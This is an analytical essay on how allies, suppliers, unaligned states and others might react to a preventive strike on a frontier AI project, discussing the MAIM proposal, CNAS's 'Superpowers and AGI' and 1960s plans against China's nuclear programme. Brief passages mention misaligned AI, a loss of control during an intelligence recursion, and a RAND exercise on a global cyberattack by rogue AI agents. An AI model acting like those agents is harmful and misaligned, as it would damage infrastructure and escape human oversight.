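# How other states would respond to a pre-emptive strike on a frontier AI project

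## The kind of attack in question, and who counts as a third party

A pre-emptive strike on a frontier AI project is an attack by one state, using missiles or a cyberattack, on another state's most advanced work in artificial intelligence, meant to stop that work before it produces something the attacker fears. Nobody has publicly reported such an attack. Strategists discuss it mainly because AI companies hope to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks, and superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. A government that believed a rival was close to either might decide to act while it still could. Some writers want states to threaten such attacks, a proposal called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). *Superpowers and AGI*, published in August 2026 by the Center for a New American Security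 (CNAS), a Washington think tank, recommends that the US government run a scenario exercise on the circumstances in which it might intervene to block a Chinese AGI, and the means it would use.

Whether such an attack would benefit the attacker depends partly on how other states respond. Karl Mueller and colleagues studied first strikes for the US Air Force in RAND's *Striking First* (2006) and concluded that such strikes usually do the attacker significant political harm abroad, especially when others do not see the threat as dire. That harm can outweigh a large military advantage. Their example is October 1973, when Israel decided not to strike Egypt first and was then attacked.

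### What the attacker would be aiming at

A frontier AI project is an effort to train AI systems at least as capable as any that exist. Training is a very large calculation, often running for weeks or months, in which software adjusts billions of numbers, called model weights, until the system performs its tasks well. The trained weights are the project's product, and anyone with a copy of them and enough hardware can run the AI.

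The calculation runs on specialised chips. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, the major sites use Nvidia's processors, Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium. The chips sit in data centres, which need power, cooling and fast connections, and the work also requires skilled engineers and researchers. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* estimates that OpenAI's data centre at Abilene in Texas will need enough electricity for the population of Seattle, a plot larger than 450 soccer fields and $32 billion. It will have more than 250 times the computing power of the machine that trained GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship model of 2023. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record power capacity for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

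Sites of that size are hard to protect. In *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations in October 2026, Connor Martin writes that data centres are vulnerable because they are big, they cannot move, and their systems depend on one another. Because of that dependence, damage to cooling or power distribution can disable a site even if its servers are intact, as the Indian newspaper Mint explains in *Why are data centres modern wartime targets?* Large sites are also hard to hide. Epoch tracks their construction using satellite images, public permits and other open sources, and publishes the results.

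Stopping a whole project would take more than damaging one building. Thirteen large American sites together held only about 15% of the AI computing power that chipmakers had delivered worldwide by late 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. A RAND researcher argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. An attacker may not need to hit that many, since delaying one company's next training run would take less than halting a country's entire AI effort. But a model's weights can survive the loss of the building that held them. When Iranian drones hit Amazon data centres in the Gulf in March 2026, most customers resumed work elsewhere from backups and copies, the Council on Foreign Relations article reports, although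 Amazon could not restore data held only at two of the sites. A developer that keeps copies of its weights in several places would presumably lose time and hardware but keep the AI it already had.

A small attack might only delay the project, but an attack large enough to do more would be much harder for other governments to ignore.

### Pre-emptive or preventive

In strategy and law, "pre-emptive" has a narrow meaning. Mueller and colleagues at RAND reserve it for an attack by a state that believes its enemy is about to strike and would rather go first than second. A state launches a preventive attack when the danger is further off, because it expects the balance of power to shift against it and would rather fight sooner than later. The Royal Australian Air Force distinguishes a preventive strike, which aims to stop an adversary from acquiring the capability to attack, from a pre-emptive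 strike, which responds to an obvious threat of attack.

Two Israeli attacks illustrate why the difference between pre-emption and prevention matters to other states. In June 1967 Israel attacked Egypt because it believed an Egyptian attack was coming, which makes this the standard example of pre-emption. In June 1981 Israeli aircraft bombed Osirak, an Iraqi nuclear reactor, because Iraq might one day use it to build a bomb. RAND's study treats that raid as classic prevention. The UN Security Council called for a ceasefire after the first attack and unanimously condemned the second. Council votes have many causes, including Cold War loyalties, so these two cases are weak evidence on their own. They are consistent, though, with Mueller and colleagues' description of international law, which accepts a truly pre-emptive attack as self-defence and usually rejects a preventive one.

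An attack on an AI project would nearly always be preventive rather than pre-emptive. Training a model is not a military attack, and a rival that trains a better one has at most acquired a means of attacking later. Burdette and Demelash (2025) treat the problem this way throughout *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) does the same, and calls it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over "ostensibly harmless activity". It makes an exception for a rival whose leading systems were visibly in an intelligence explosion, a runaway process in which AI rapidly builds better AI. A government might then accept even a risk of nuclear war. Strictly speaking, that attack would still be preventive, because the rival would be about to gain a capability rather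 than use it. An attack would be pre-emptive only if the attacker had good reason to think that the other side was about to use its AI to strike.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) names a second possible motive besides fear of a rival's power: the project might produce a misaligned system, one that pursues aims its makers never intended. The old pair of terms fits this motive badly, because the danger would come from an accident. That danger would threaten third parties as much as the attacker, so a government acting on this motive could tell other states that it had acted for them too. A state that bombed a rival merely to stay ahead could not plausibly say this. Other states might not believe it in either case, because a state with either motive would have every reason to claim the second.

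Governments also have a reason to call preventive attacks "pre-emptive", since the word sounds lawful. The US National Security Strategy of 2002 used it for strikes on threats that were not imminent, and that usage has carried over into the AI debate. Nearly every published version of a "pre-emptive strike" on an AI project is a preventive attack.

Burdette and Demelash estimate that the probability of war is low. They also find that a state that already has AGI and wants to remain the only one poses a greater risk than a state trying to stop a rival from getting AGI first. If they are right, the likelier attacker would already be ahead, so it would have some trouble convincing third parties that it was the one in danger.

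### What outsiders would see

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* describes forms of sabotage in rough order of severity, from cyber attacks and model poisoning (tampering that corrupts how a system learns or behaves) to, in extreme cases, the destruction of data centres or chip supply chains. What third parties would know about an attack is more useful for predicting their response than how severe it is.

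**Covert sabotage** leaves other governments knowing very little. A training run fails, or equipment breaks, and the attacker says nothing. The victim may not know it was attacked, or may know and prefer to keep quiet. Other governments can respond in public only once somebody has made a case about who did it. AI may make this attribution harder. If AI agents can plausibly act on their own, a state accused of sabotage can also blame them. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise, run by RAND staff, in which participants played the US president's senior security advisers and had to recommend a response to a global cyber attack by rogue AI agents. Attribution emerged as a key need for shaping international responses.

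**An acknowledged cyber attack** may cause no visible damage and kill no one. Third parties know whom to condemn but have no agreed sense of how serious the act was, and a government that wants to stay out of the quarrel can use that doubt as an excuse. Many real cases would fall between this kind and the first, with the attacker denying responsibility and the victim presenting evidence that convinces its friends.

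**A kinetic attack** uses physical force, such as missiles, drones or bombs. It is nearly impossible to hide, because outsiders see the damage and may be affected by it. Martin writes for the Council on Foreign Relations that in October 2026 Ukrainian drones knocked out three data centres belonging to Yandex, Russia's largest internet company, and Russians had trouble sending emails, making payments and finding their way around. Hall (2026), in *Why Data Centers Have Become Military Targets*, counts the Gulf, Russia and Ukraine as parts of a new front in war. None of the targets was a frontier AI project. Martin cites a Kremlin-aligned university's estimate that Russia is as much as three to five years behind the United States and China in AI. The strikes still show how quickly an attack on data centres can disrupt ordinary services.

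Covert sabotage can become an acknowledged attack years later through a leak, an investigation or a boast. By then, third parties will have had time to get used to the result.

### Who the third parties are

A third party is anyone other than the attacker and the state under attack. That includes most of the world, so it helps to group third parties by what they stand to lose and what they can do.

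| Third party | What it has to worry about | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker's allies | Losing the attacker's protection; getting dragged into its war | Grant or refuse bases, airspace and intelligence |
| The target's allies | The worth of their treaties; coming next | Military help; sanctions on the attacker |
| States that host or supply the project | Their own sites, factories and exports | Keep up or cut off chips, machinery, land and power |
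| Unaligned states | Trade with both sides; a precedent against weaker countries | UN votes; mediation; staying out of sanctions |
| International bodies | Their own rules and their members' quarrels | Resolutions, investigations, inspections |
| Companies and insurers | Property, staff and customers | Leave, move work elsewhere, raise prices |
| Publics | Prices, lost services, fear of war and perhaps of AI itself | Protests, votes, boycotts |

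Some states fit more than one row, which makes them awkward to classify. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips and relies on the United States for its defence. The United Arab Emirates hosts American companies' data centres within reach of Iranian drones. Many of the states worth watching are middle powers, countries with economic or diplomatic weight that cannot compete with the United States or China at the AI frontier.

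Most of these states are tied to the conflict mainly by their dependence on the attacker, or on the state attacked, for trade, technology or protection. AI makes this dependence rather lopsided. Almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States in May 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), which also warns that many traditional US allies risk falling behind in building new ones. Gulf states are offering energy and capital to attract developers. A country that rents its AI from abroad has a direct interest in the survival of the data centres it relies on, and a reason not to offend their owners.

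Companies belong on the list of third parties because they can react faster and less formally than foreign ministries. Insurers, for example, can raise their prices when they think the risk has increased, whatever diplomats are saying. Martin notes that insuring data centres in the Gulf has become more expensive since the Iranian strikes, and that none of the big cloud providers there can reasonably promise customers that the disruption won't happen again.

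### What they can say and do

Short of taking action, a government's main options are to endorse the attack, stay silent, express regret or condemn it. Regret leaves it the most flexibility, because "deep concern" and a call for restraint on all sides commit it to almost nothing, and either camp can read them as sympathy. Silence is harder to interpret, since it may mean approval, fear or ignorance of what happened.

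Actions demand more of a third party than statements do. It can open its bases and airspace to the attacker or close them, and it can share intelligence with one side. It can also impose sanctions, stop supplying chips or machinery, or send military help, from air defences to troops. Diplomatic steps, such as recalling an ambassador, fall somewhere between statements and actions. Possible victims have already been advised to plan some of these measures themselves. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends that the United States commit in advance to responses such as economic sanctions and diplomatic consequences if anyone attacks American AI infrastructure. Sanctions do far more damage when other countries join in, so even a victim's own retaliation depends partly on third parties.

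What a government says and what it does can point in opposite directions. It may condemn an attack at the United Nations while its radar operators go on passing data to the attacker. So four questions need asking about each third party in each case:

1. What did it say in public?
2. What did it say in private, to other governments or among its own officials?
3. What did it do?
4. What did it stand to lose?

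The second question is the hardest to answer. Officials write down their private views, but archives open decades later, so the record is far better for the 1960s than for 2026, where much of it comes from unnamed officials who have their own reasons for talking. The fourth question is a check on the answers to the other three. If a state that buys its weapons from the attacker stays silent, that reveals little about its opinion of the attack. If the same state condemns the attack and accepts the consequences, the condemnation is much stronger evidence.

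## What proposals to strike AI projects assume about other states

The best-known argument for threatening AI projects is *Superintelligence Strategy*, which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published in March 2025. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research group. Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang was then running Scale AI, which prepares data for training AI systems. Their proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), is named after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear stand-off in which neither side attacks because the other could still destroy it in return.

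### The argument for MAIM

The argument starts from the advantage superintelligence would give a state that had it alone. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that a country with sole access to superhuman AI scientists could invent weapons faster than anyone else, perhaps including defences good enough to make a rival's nuclear missiles useless. Rivals could not rely on that country's promises to behave well. In the paper's example, American promises would not reassure Russia. Hendrycks and Khoja think the most likely route to such a lead is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out all AI research without human researchers. A recursion could also end with nobody in control of the result.

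The argument continues that rivals would see this coming and could act against it. Data centres are too big and give off too much heat to be easily built underground, and security at most AI companies is lax. So a state that feared it was about to lose everything would sabotage the project.

Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a worried state moves from espionage to covert sabotage, then to open cyber attacks, and finally to kinetic attacks on data centres. The state uses each step to warn its rival that worse will follow. Unlike mutual assured destruction (MAD), which works through retaliation, MAIM relies on attacking first to disable the project before it succeeds. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this approach with American action against Iran's nuclear programme.

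MAIM is partly a forecast and partly a policy. The forecast, as Oscar Delaney summarises it in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, is that great powers will fear for their survival if a rival builds artificial superintelligence (ASI) alone, and will therefore attack the computing and energy infrastructure behind it. The policy is a set of measures to make that situation less dangerous. States would explain the escalation ladder in advance and agree in multilateral talks on red lines, meaning the kinds of AI development that would provoke sabotage. They would avoid protecting their data centres in ways that look like a drastic escalation, and would let others verify some of their activity, for instance by checking where chips are or by using AI to help inspect data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja say a minimal version needs no new treaty, while more stable versions include verification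 and enforcement.

If Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is only a forecast, third parties have to prepare for attacks, but the attacker doesn't need their approval. If it is a policy, some of them have to take part in the talks it requires, and the attacker will face much milder consequences if other governments regard the attacks as legitimate.

### Allies, Russia and the suppliers

Hendrycks and Khoja write mostly about the great powers and mention other states only a few times. In one place, they claim that if a state began an intelligence recursion, even its allies would have good reason to be gravely concerned, because a loss of control would threaten them too. This is the closest the essay comes to saying that other states might welcome an attack.

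The claim that other states would be worried about a frontier AI project is plausible, but worried states would not necessarily support an attack on it. If Japan or Germany became frightened of an American project, either could complain in private, ask for inspections or join other allies in pressing for a pause. Both would have strong reasons not to welcome a Chinese missile strike on Texas, since they rely on the United States for their defence.

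Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' work or stealing their best models. So a state that looks like a bystander to the contest between the United States and China could be the attacker, and the United States would have more than one state to suspect if one of its training runs failed in suspicious circumstances.

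Wildeford and Delaney object that MAIM would not work as MAD has, partly because it would be hard to tell who carried out an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM doesn't depend on attribution, because the risk of sabotage deters a developer whether or not anyone can trace it. That seems right about deterrence, but they also expect attackers to be able to justify themselves diplomatically, and a state can't justify an attack that it denies. It would have to either admit the attack and defend it, or keep it secret and avoid having to defend it, at least until someone finds out.

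The essay also treats the supply chain for AI hardware as a weak point because powerful states could block it for months or years. Third countries control much of that chain, notably Taiwan and the Netherlands, where ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest patterns on chips. A state that wants to cut off a rival's chips must persuade these countries to cooperate or force them to. Countries that cooperate become part of the campaign and may face retaliation, while those that refuse are harmed if the attacker blocks the supply anyway. Hendrycks and Khoja do not discuss how to get their consent.

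### Self-defence or coercion

Soon after MAIM appeared, Iskander Rehman, Michael Mazarr and Karl Mueller of RAND criticised it, calling the threat to sabotage another state's AI development "unilateral and coercive". Mueller had led the 2006 study of first strikes.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that threatening sabotage is self-defence, not aggression. In their view, the coercive act is the attempt to gain total dominance through superintelligence, and a state that threatens to sabotage that attempt is only trying to preserve some balance of power. They even say that a bid for such dominance can count as an act of war.

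This argument depends on the word "imminent". Hendrycks and Khoja say that powerful nations will regard a rival with sole control of superintelligence as an imminent threat to their existence, but in that case the capability is imminent, not an attack. A third party that accepted this reasoning would in effect be accepting preventive war, and would have to consider which of its own neighbours might use the same reasoning against it.

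Hendrycks and Khoja concede that people do not yet widely regard building superintelligence as a grave escalation. They expect this to change because norms adapt to strategic realities, and they argue that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd to many people in 1930. Once national security experts understand what superintelligence means, they argue, norms should become more accepting of efforts to disrupt it, and states will then have no trouble justifying sabotage at home or abroad.

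MAD shows that norms can change, but it is a poor precedent for MAIM in two ways. First, people changed their minds about nuclear weapons after they had seen two cities destroyed in 1945, and they kept adjusting through years of tests and crises. A strike on a superintelligence project would have to come before anyone had seen what superintelligence could do, so the attacker would need the new norm in place before the most persuasive evidence for it existed. Second, governments learned to live with threats of nuclear retaliation, whereas MAIM, as Hendrycks and Khoja themselves stress, works through pre-emption. Governments never accepted that a nuclear power could bomb a rival's weapons programme whenever it felt threatened.

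It also matters whose minds change. The essay expects national security experts to come round first, and perhaps they will. An attacker would need a good many other people as well, at different times:

- Allies would have to agree before the attack if the attacker wanted their bases, airspace or intelligence. They would probably have to agree in secret and on short notice.
- Chip-making countries would have to agree beforehand to cut off the target. They would then have to hold to that for as long as the target was trying to rebuild, which could be years.
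- Members of the UN Security Council would take a position within days, using whatever the attacker was willing to show them.
- Publics and companies would react to lost services and the fear of war. Most of them would never have heard the strategic argument.

An expert consensus in Washington or Beijing could produce the attack without producing any of this support.

There is also little sign that the two governments most concerned, the United States and China, have accepted the premises. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published an essay calling for a global slowdown in AI development and for continued limits on selling advanced chips to China. KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that President Trump then called the demands for his administration to slow AI down part of a "SICK conspiracy"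 that could let China overtake the United States. Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, complained of fearmongering and confrontation. Trump sees slowing down as the danger, so he is not close to agreeing that a race for superintelligence is an act of war, at least when the United States is the one racing.

There is some evidence on the other side. Chinese leaders have warned about the risks of foreign actors with advanced AI, and the day after Amodei's essay a senior Chinese security official accused "certain nations" of using their AI advantages to hold back other countries. The reasoning behind MAIM also starts from concern about a rival's lead, so these complaints could develop into a case for sabotage. But it would be a Chinese case against American projects, and American allies would be hard to persuade.

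### What outsiders could check

Several critics say that MAIM has no clear red lines. Hendrycks and Khoja propose one, arguing that an intelligence recursion, in which a huge fleet of AIs designs its successors with full autonomy, would warrant disruption. They add that deterrence can work without exact thresholds. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyber attack on the country's infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have never said how destructive it would have to be, but rivals seem unwilling to test the threshold. Laws also constrain behaviour despite using inexact words such as "reasonable".

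A vague legal standard works because a court eventually decides what it means and both parties have to accept the ruling. No such court would exist after an attack on an AI project, so third parties would have to decide for themselves whether the attacker had been reasonable. Vagueness may make a rival more cautious, as Hendrycks and Khoja say, but it also lets each government reach the conclusion that suits it.

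Even an exact red line would be hard to apply from outside. Satellite images and building permits don't show whether the AI systems in a data centre are designing their successors or answering customers' questions, and they don't show how much of the work people still do. An attacker would need informants, stolen documents or access to the developer's networks, and it would lose those sources if it published what it learned from them. Governments also remember that Colin Powell presented secret US intelligence on Iraq's weapons programmes to the Security Council in February 2003, and that inspectors found no stockpiles after the invasion.

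Jason Ross Arnold, another critic, argues that poor visibility combined with sudden jumps in capability could catch states off guard. Rehman and his colleagues worry about premature attacks based on poor intelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja accept both points but say that they apply to any race for superintelligence, with or without MAIM. That may be a good defence of MAIM as a theory, but it would be of little use to a government defending a particular attack, because other states would want to know whether the targeted project had really been about to do what the attacker said.

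The speed of a recursion also affects how much support an attacker could gather. David Abecassis argues that it could take only days or weeks, too fast for rivals to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put it at months to years. If Abecassis is right, an attacker would have to strike before explaining its reasons, and its allies would get a few hours' notice at most. A recursion lasting a year would leave time to brief allies, demand inspections and take the matter to the United Nations. It would also give the target's friends time to organise against an attack.

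Wildeford and Delaney raise a more basic doubt about whether either the United States or China could gain a decisive advantage, pointing out that the two are probably only months apart in AI. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion could turn a small lead into an enormous one. They may be right, but other states would see that one country had bombed another with similar AI products, and many would conclude that the attacker was protecting its industry.

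Hendrycks and Khoja's escalation ladder can itself produce evidence for a sceptical outsider. They argue that if a state has repeatedly warned its rival and proposed inspections, and the rival has refused them and fortified its sites, the attacker will have ample confirmation of the rival's intentions. A foreign ministry can read and cite a record of refused inspections, and the record doesn't expose any spies. The fortifications are weaker evidence because, after the strikes in the Gulf and Russia, any owner of a large data centre has an ordinary reason to protect it. The record also builds up only if the attacker behaves openly and patiently, which is difficult to combine with covert sabotage on the lower rungs.

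### When the attacker is already ahead

MAIM's defenders have in mind an attacker that is falling behind and wants to stop the leader from getting too far ahead to catch. Burdette and Demelash worry more about a state that already has AGI and attacks to remain the only state that has it.

The summary of CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* divides the race between the United States and China into four phases: both are pursuing AGI, one is on the cusp of it, one has it and the other does not, or both have it. MAIM is about the second phase. The attack that Burdette and Demelash consider likelier comes in the third, when one state has AGI and the other is catching up. These two situations are very different for third parties.

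Hendrycks and Khoja justify sabotage as a way to preserve a balance of power, and they call it unilateral and coercive to pursue total dominance through superintelligence. A state that bombed its only competitor to keep a monopoly would be destroying that balance, so the self-defence argument would count against it. Anyone persuaded by the case for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) would have to side with the state that was attacked.

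A strike by a state that is already the only one with AGI would be the least defensible kind, but public criticism of it could still be fairly quiet. Other countries would want access to the AGI or fear what it could do to them, and allies in particular might depend on the attacker more than ever. Other governments could judge the attack much more harshly in private.

Third parties also affect whether such an attack happens. In the general theory of preventive war, a leader attacks only if they believe that a large and lasting shift in power is coming, that an attack would stop it, that their state could bear the consequences, and that no less damaging option would work. The last two beliefs depend partly on third parties. Sanctions or the loss of bases would make the consequences worse for the attacker, and cooperation on limiting chip exports would give it a less damaging way to slow a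 rival down.

The CNAS summary casts doubt on the first belief, arguing that AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance. A state with AGI would still need to find valuable tasks for it and perform them at a reasonable cost, and it would sometimes fail. The summary also warns that the phases could be hard to tell apart if AGI arrives gradually or its arrival cannot be observed. A government could use both points to argue that the attacker had panicked.

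### The reception of "Superpowers and AGI"

The reaction to the report gave a little evidence of how people outside the US government respond to talk of a strike. The report's recommendations, its author's comments on it and the headlines about it all differed.

The summary that CNAS published on 27 August 2026 has nine recommendations. Besides the scenario exercise on intervention, they include opening diplomatic channels on AI with China and with allies, and preparing to steal AGI technology if China gets it first. The summary doesn't mention military strikes. It also finds that AGI is not the guiding aim of China's AI community the way it is in Silicon Valley, and might never be. This finding would weaken any claim that China was bidding for dominance.

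According to TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, the body of the report presents sabotage by infiltration or cyber attack as one way to stop a state that is ahead, and suggests that cyber attacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation. Kinetic attacks are the final option, and the report describes them as the most dangerous.

Its author, Jacob Stokes, a former national security official in the Obama administration, went somewhat further at an online event on 3 September. He said that US agencies, including the Department of Defense and the National Security Agency, should begin to assess what intelligence they would need to justify such actions. The Chinese-language Canadian news site 华侨网 described the event in *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心* (2026), whose title calls the proposal extremely reckless. Stokes was asking only for preparation, but agencies that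 have worked out what would justify a strike are closer to ordering one than a few officials in an exercise are.

Headline writers skipped these distinctions. TechRadar's headline had Stokes telling the government to bomb Chinese data centres, and in Germany the headline of WinFuture's *Irrer Vorschlag* (2026) described a crazy proposal for the United States to bomb them. *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), on the website of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, is an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents. A notice on the page warns readers not to report it as the view of the OECD or its members.

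Little of this coverage was favourable. TechRadar asked whether the same reasoning would entitle China to bomb American data centres. 华侨网 reported that William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight in Washington, warned of a shooting war between two nuclear powers. Technology sites and critics of the arms industry do not represent world opinion, and a strange proposal gets more attention when the headline is outraged. But if norms were already shifting as Hendrycks and Khoja expect, somebody in the coverage would probably have said that the idea made sense.

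The most prominent response in China was a commentary in the state-run Global Times, *Military strikes on China's data centers?*, which equated talk of using force against civilian infrastructure with terrorism. It said that the report floated a "preemptive strike", whereas 华侨网 used the Chinese term for a preventive one. Part of the commentary seems to be addressed to other countries. It warned that the global digital order will collapse if any nation's supercomputers, chip plants or power grids can be labelled a strategic threat. A government in Brazil or Indonesia could agree with that without taking China's side on anything else.

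No Chinese ministry is known to have commented on the report. KPBS reported that the foreign ministry responded to Amodei's essay on 14 September, even though he was asking for limits on chip sales, not missile strikes. The contrast may mean little, since Guo was replying to a question at a press conference and perhaps nobody asked him about the think tank. Beijing may also have preferred to leave the matter to a newspaper, which can express anger without committing the government to anything. 华侨网 told readers that a think tank's report is not a decision by the US government.

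The most specific threat came from Hu Xijin, a former editor of Global Times who holds no government post. The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 reported in *胡錫進：美國若敢做這件事 中國應打擊美國本土目標* that he wrote on 4 September that China should treat an attack on its data centres as a declaration of war. He said China should first hit American military bases and data centres in the Asia-Pacific, and then targets in the United States. Many of those bases are in Japan and South Korea, so the first strikes Hu proposed could hit countries that had no part in the decision to attack.

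It isn't clear what allied governments thought of the report. German press coverage isn't evidence of what officials in Berlin thought, and governments have little reason to comment on a think tank's scenarios when doing so would annoy Washington or Beijing. If Japanese or South Korean officials read Hu's post, they had a more practical reason than most to ask Washington privately what it intended.

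## Attacks considered and dropped: China in the 1960s and North Korea in 1994

In 1963 and again in 1964, American officials tried to interest the Soviet Union in stopping China's nuclear programme, by force if necessary. In 1969 a Soviet official asked an American what Washington would do if Soviet forces attacked the same programme. In 1994 the Pentagon prepared to bomb a North Korean reactor while Seoul, an ally's capital, lay within range of North Korean guns. None of these attacks took place, but the cases are useful because other governments could object or refuse to help before anyone had decided whether to attack, whereas most third parties learn of an attack from the news.

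### Washington sounds out Moscow, 1963

One of President Kennedy's advisers recalled that Kennedy expected China's first nuclear test to be the worst event of the decade. Burr and Richelson (2000), in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, used declassified records to reconstruct what he tried to do about it. The head of his arms control agency remembered him thinking aloud about using an "anonymous airplane" to destroy China's nuclear sites, or letting the Soviet Union do it.

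Soviet help mattered for military as well as diplomatic reasons, since the Soviet Union was China's treaty ally. In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the US armed services, reported that using overt force against China was unrealistic. They said that if the United States acted alone, it would risk retaliation and escalation and would find the attack hard to justify to other countries. They thought China might give in quickly if the Soviet Union cooperated with the United States, but they doubted that Moscow would do so.

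Civilian officials were more hopeful, because the Soviet Union had stopped helping the Chinese programme and was quarrelling openly with Beijing. In May McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, proposed a private talk about China to the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. Dobrynin complained instead about the multilateral force, a planned NATO fleet armed with nuclear missiles that would give West Germany a say in their use. Arthur Barber, a Pentagon official, concluded that Moscow would never help against China unless Washington dropped or changed that plan. His paper proposed a series of steps, beginning with political persuasion led by Moscow and ending with joint American and Soviet air strikes.

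Kennedy was willing to discuss trading the missile force for Soviet consent. Dean Rusk, his secretary of state, objected that the NATO allies were too deeply involved in the force for the United States to give it up. West Germany would have lost out in the trade, although it had no part in the Chinese question. Britain's prime minister, Harold Macmillan, suggested the milder step of sending the Chinese a joint note with the Russians.

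The National Security Archive's *The possibility of an accidental drop on Chinese nuclear facilities* (2014) cites the diary of Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission. His entry for 21 June 1963, about a White House meeting on the coming test-ban talks, mentions the possibility of an "accidental drop". The passage is missing from the State Department's published history. Presenting a bombing as an accident would presumably have spared both governments from having to justify it.

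Averell Harriman went to Moscow in July to negotiate the test ban. Kennedy told him to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against China's nuclear development or accept American action. Historians still disagree about whether "action" meant a military strike. Khrushchev gave no encouragement. He played down the quarrel with Beijing and said that China would become more restrained once it had nuclear weapons, because countries without them shouted loudest. Harriman reported in *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union* that Khrushchev and his foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, had brushed off the subject of nuclear spread several times. He expected that if he pressed them, they would only bring up the missile force again.

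The Soviet government was harder on China in public. In August 1963 it announced that it had repeatedly tried to convince Beijing that preventing the spread of nuclear weapons served peace. In October Gromyko told Kennedy that a non-proliferation treaty would make China's political situation more difficult. Moscow would argue with China openly and help isolate it by treaty, but it would not discuss force with the Americans even in private. Burr and Richelson think Khrushchev feared a leak. A Chinese delegation had just broken off bitter talks in Moscow, and if word had got out that he was plotting with Washington against a fellow communist state, he would have lost credibility throughout the communist world.

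### Taiwan offers commandos

Taiwan's government wanted an attack on China's nuclear sites. It claimed to be the rightful government of all China, and a Chinese bomb would probably end its hopes of returning to the mainland. In September 1963 Chiang Ching-kuo, the president's son and security chief, visited Washington and raised the idea several times. He proposed a commando raid on the sites with American transport and technical help.

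Bundy told Chiang that the United States was very interested in anything that would delay China's programme, but such plans needed careful study. He also warned against actions that might push Beijing back towards Moscow or start a major war. Kennedy asked whether anyone could fly 300 to 500 men to a site as distant as Baotou without losing the planes. Chiang replied that CIA officials had called the operation feasible. Kennedy had heard confident forecasts before the failed landing of Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs in 1961, and he wanted better intelligence first. The two governments agreed to set up a joint planning group, but Burr and Richelson could find no details of its work.

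Baotou also turned out to be the wrong target. American analysts thought it held a plutonium reactor, but it was a plant for nuclear fuel components. China made its first bomb from uranium enriched at Lanzhou, which the Americans believed was unfinished. A commando raid that destroyed Baotou might well have started a crisis without stopping the test.

### Why Johnson's advisers decided against an attack

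In April 1964, five months after Lyndon Johnson succeeded Kennedy, the State Department planner Robert Johnson finished a top-secret study of the options for action against China's nuclear plants. *An Exploration of the Possible Bases for Action* (Johnson, 1964) concluded that a Chinese bomb was not dangerous enough to justify great political damage or high military risks. A successful attack would put the plants out of operation for perhaps four or five years, and Washington would then have to decide whether to attack again in worse conditions.

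He assumed that an open attack needed a political justification. He ruled out a plain power play as too damaging, even a joint one with the Soviet Union. That left two possible justifications, and he found problems with both.

One was Chinese aggression, such as a major attack on India or South Korea. Even then, he expected Asian and European governments to weigh their dislike of a Chinese bomb against their fear of a wider war. If the United States threatened the nuclear sites during a crisis, he thought those governments would put more pressure on Washington than on Beijing to stop.

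The other was arms control. Other countries might accept an attack on China if it openly flouted worldwide treaties against making or spreading nuclear weapons. But China would probably test a bomb before anyone had negotiated them, and would then count as an existing nuclear power. France was building its own arsenal and was unlikely to support such treaties, and without French support the Soviet Union would not single out China.

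American officials had also been reassuring Asian governments that a Chinese bomb would change very little, so they would have had trouble explaining why they had to destroy the plants that made it. Robert Johnson expected Beijing to stress the racial side of any American threat, which would have appealed to countries that had recently been colonies. He thought covert action was the most politically feasible option, but warned that China might retaliate against Taiwan if Taiwanese troops took part.

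The main decision came on 15 September 1964, at a meeting of Rusk, Bundy, the defense secretary Robert McNamara and the CIA director John McCone. They agreed that letting China test was better than taking "unprovoked unilateral U.S. military action". They would consider attacking the nuclear sites only if the United States and China were already fighting. They also wanted to ask Moscow about a joint warning to China, or even joint preventive military action. The president approved all this the same day.

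McCone (1964) wrote in *Memorandum for the Record* that Rusk, at the lunch, saw little value in a spy flight to find out when China would test, because he knew of no political action he would take with that information. After a long discussion, McCone answered that Washington might raise the matter with Moscow and with allies in Europe and the Far East, and should certainly discuss it with Thailand, Laos and South Vietnam.

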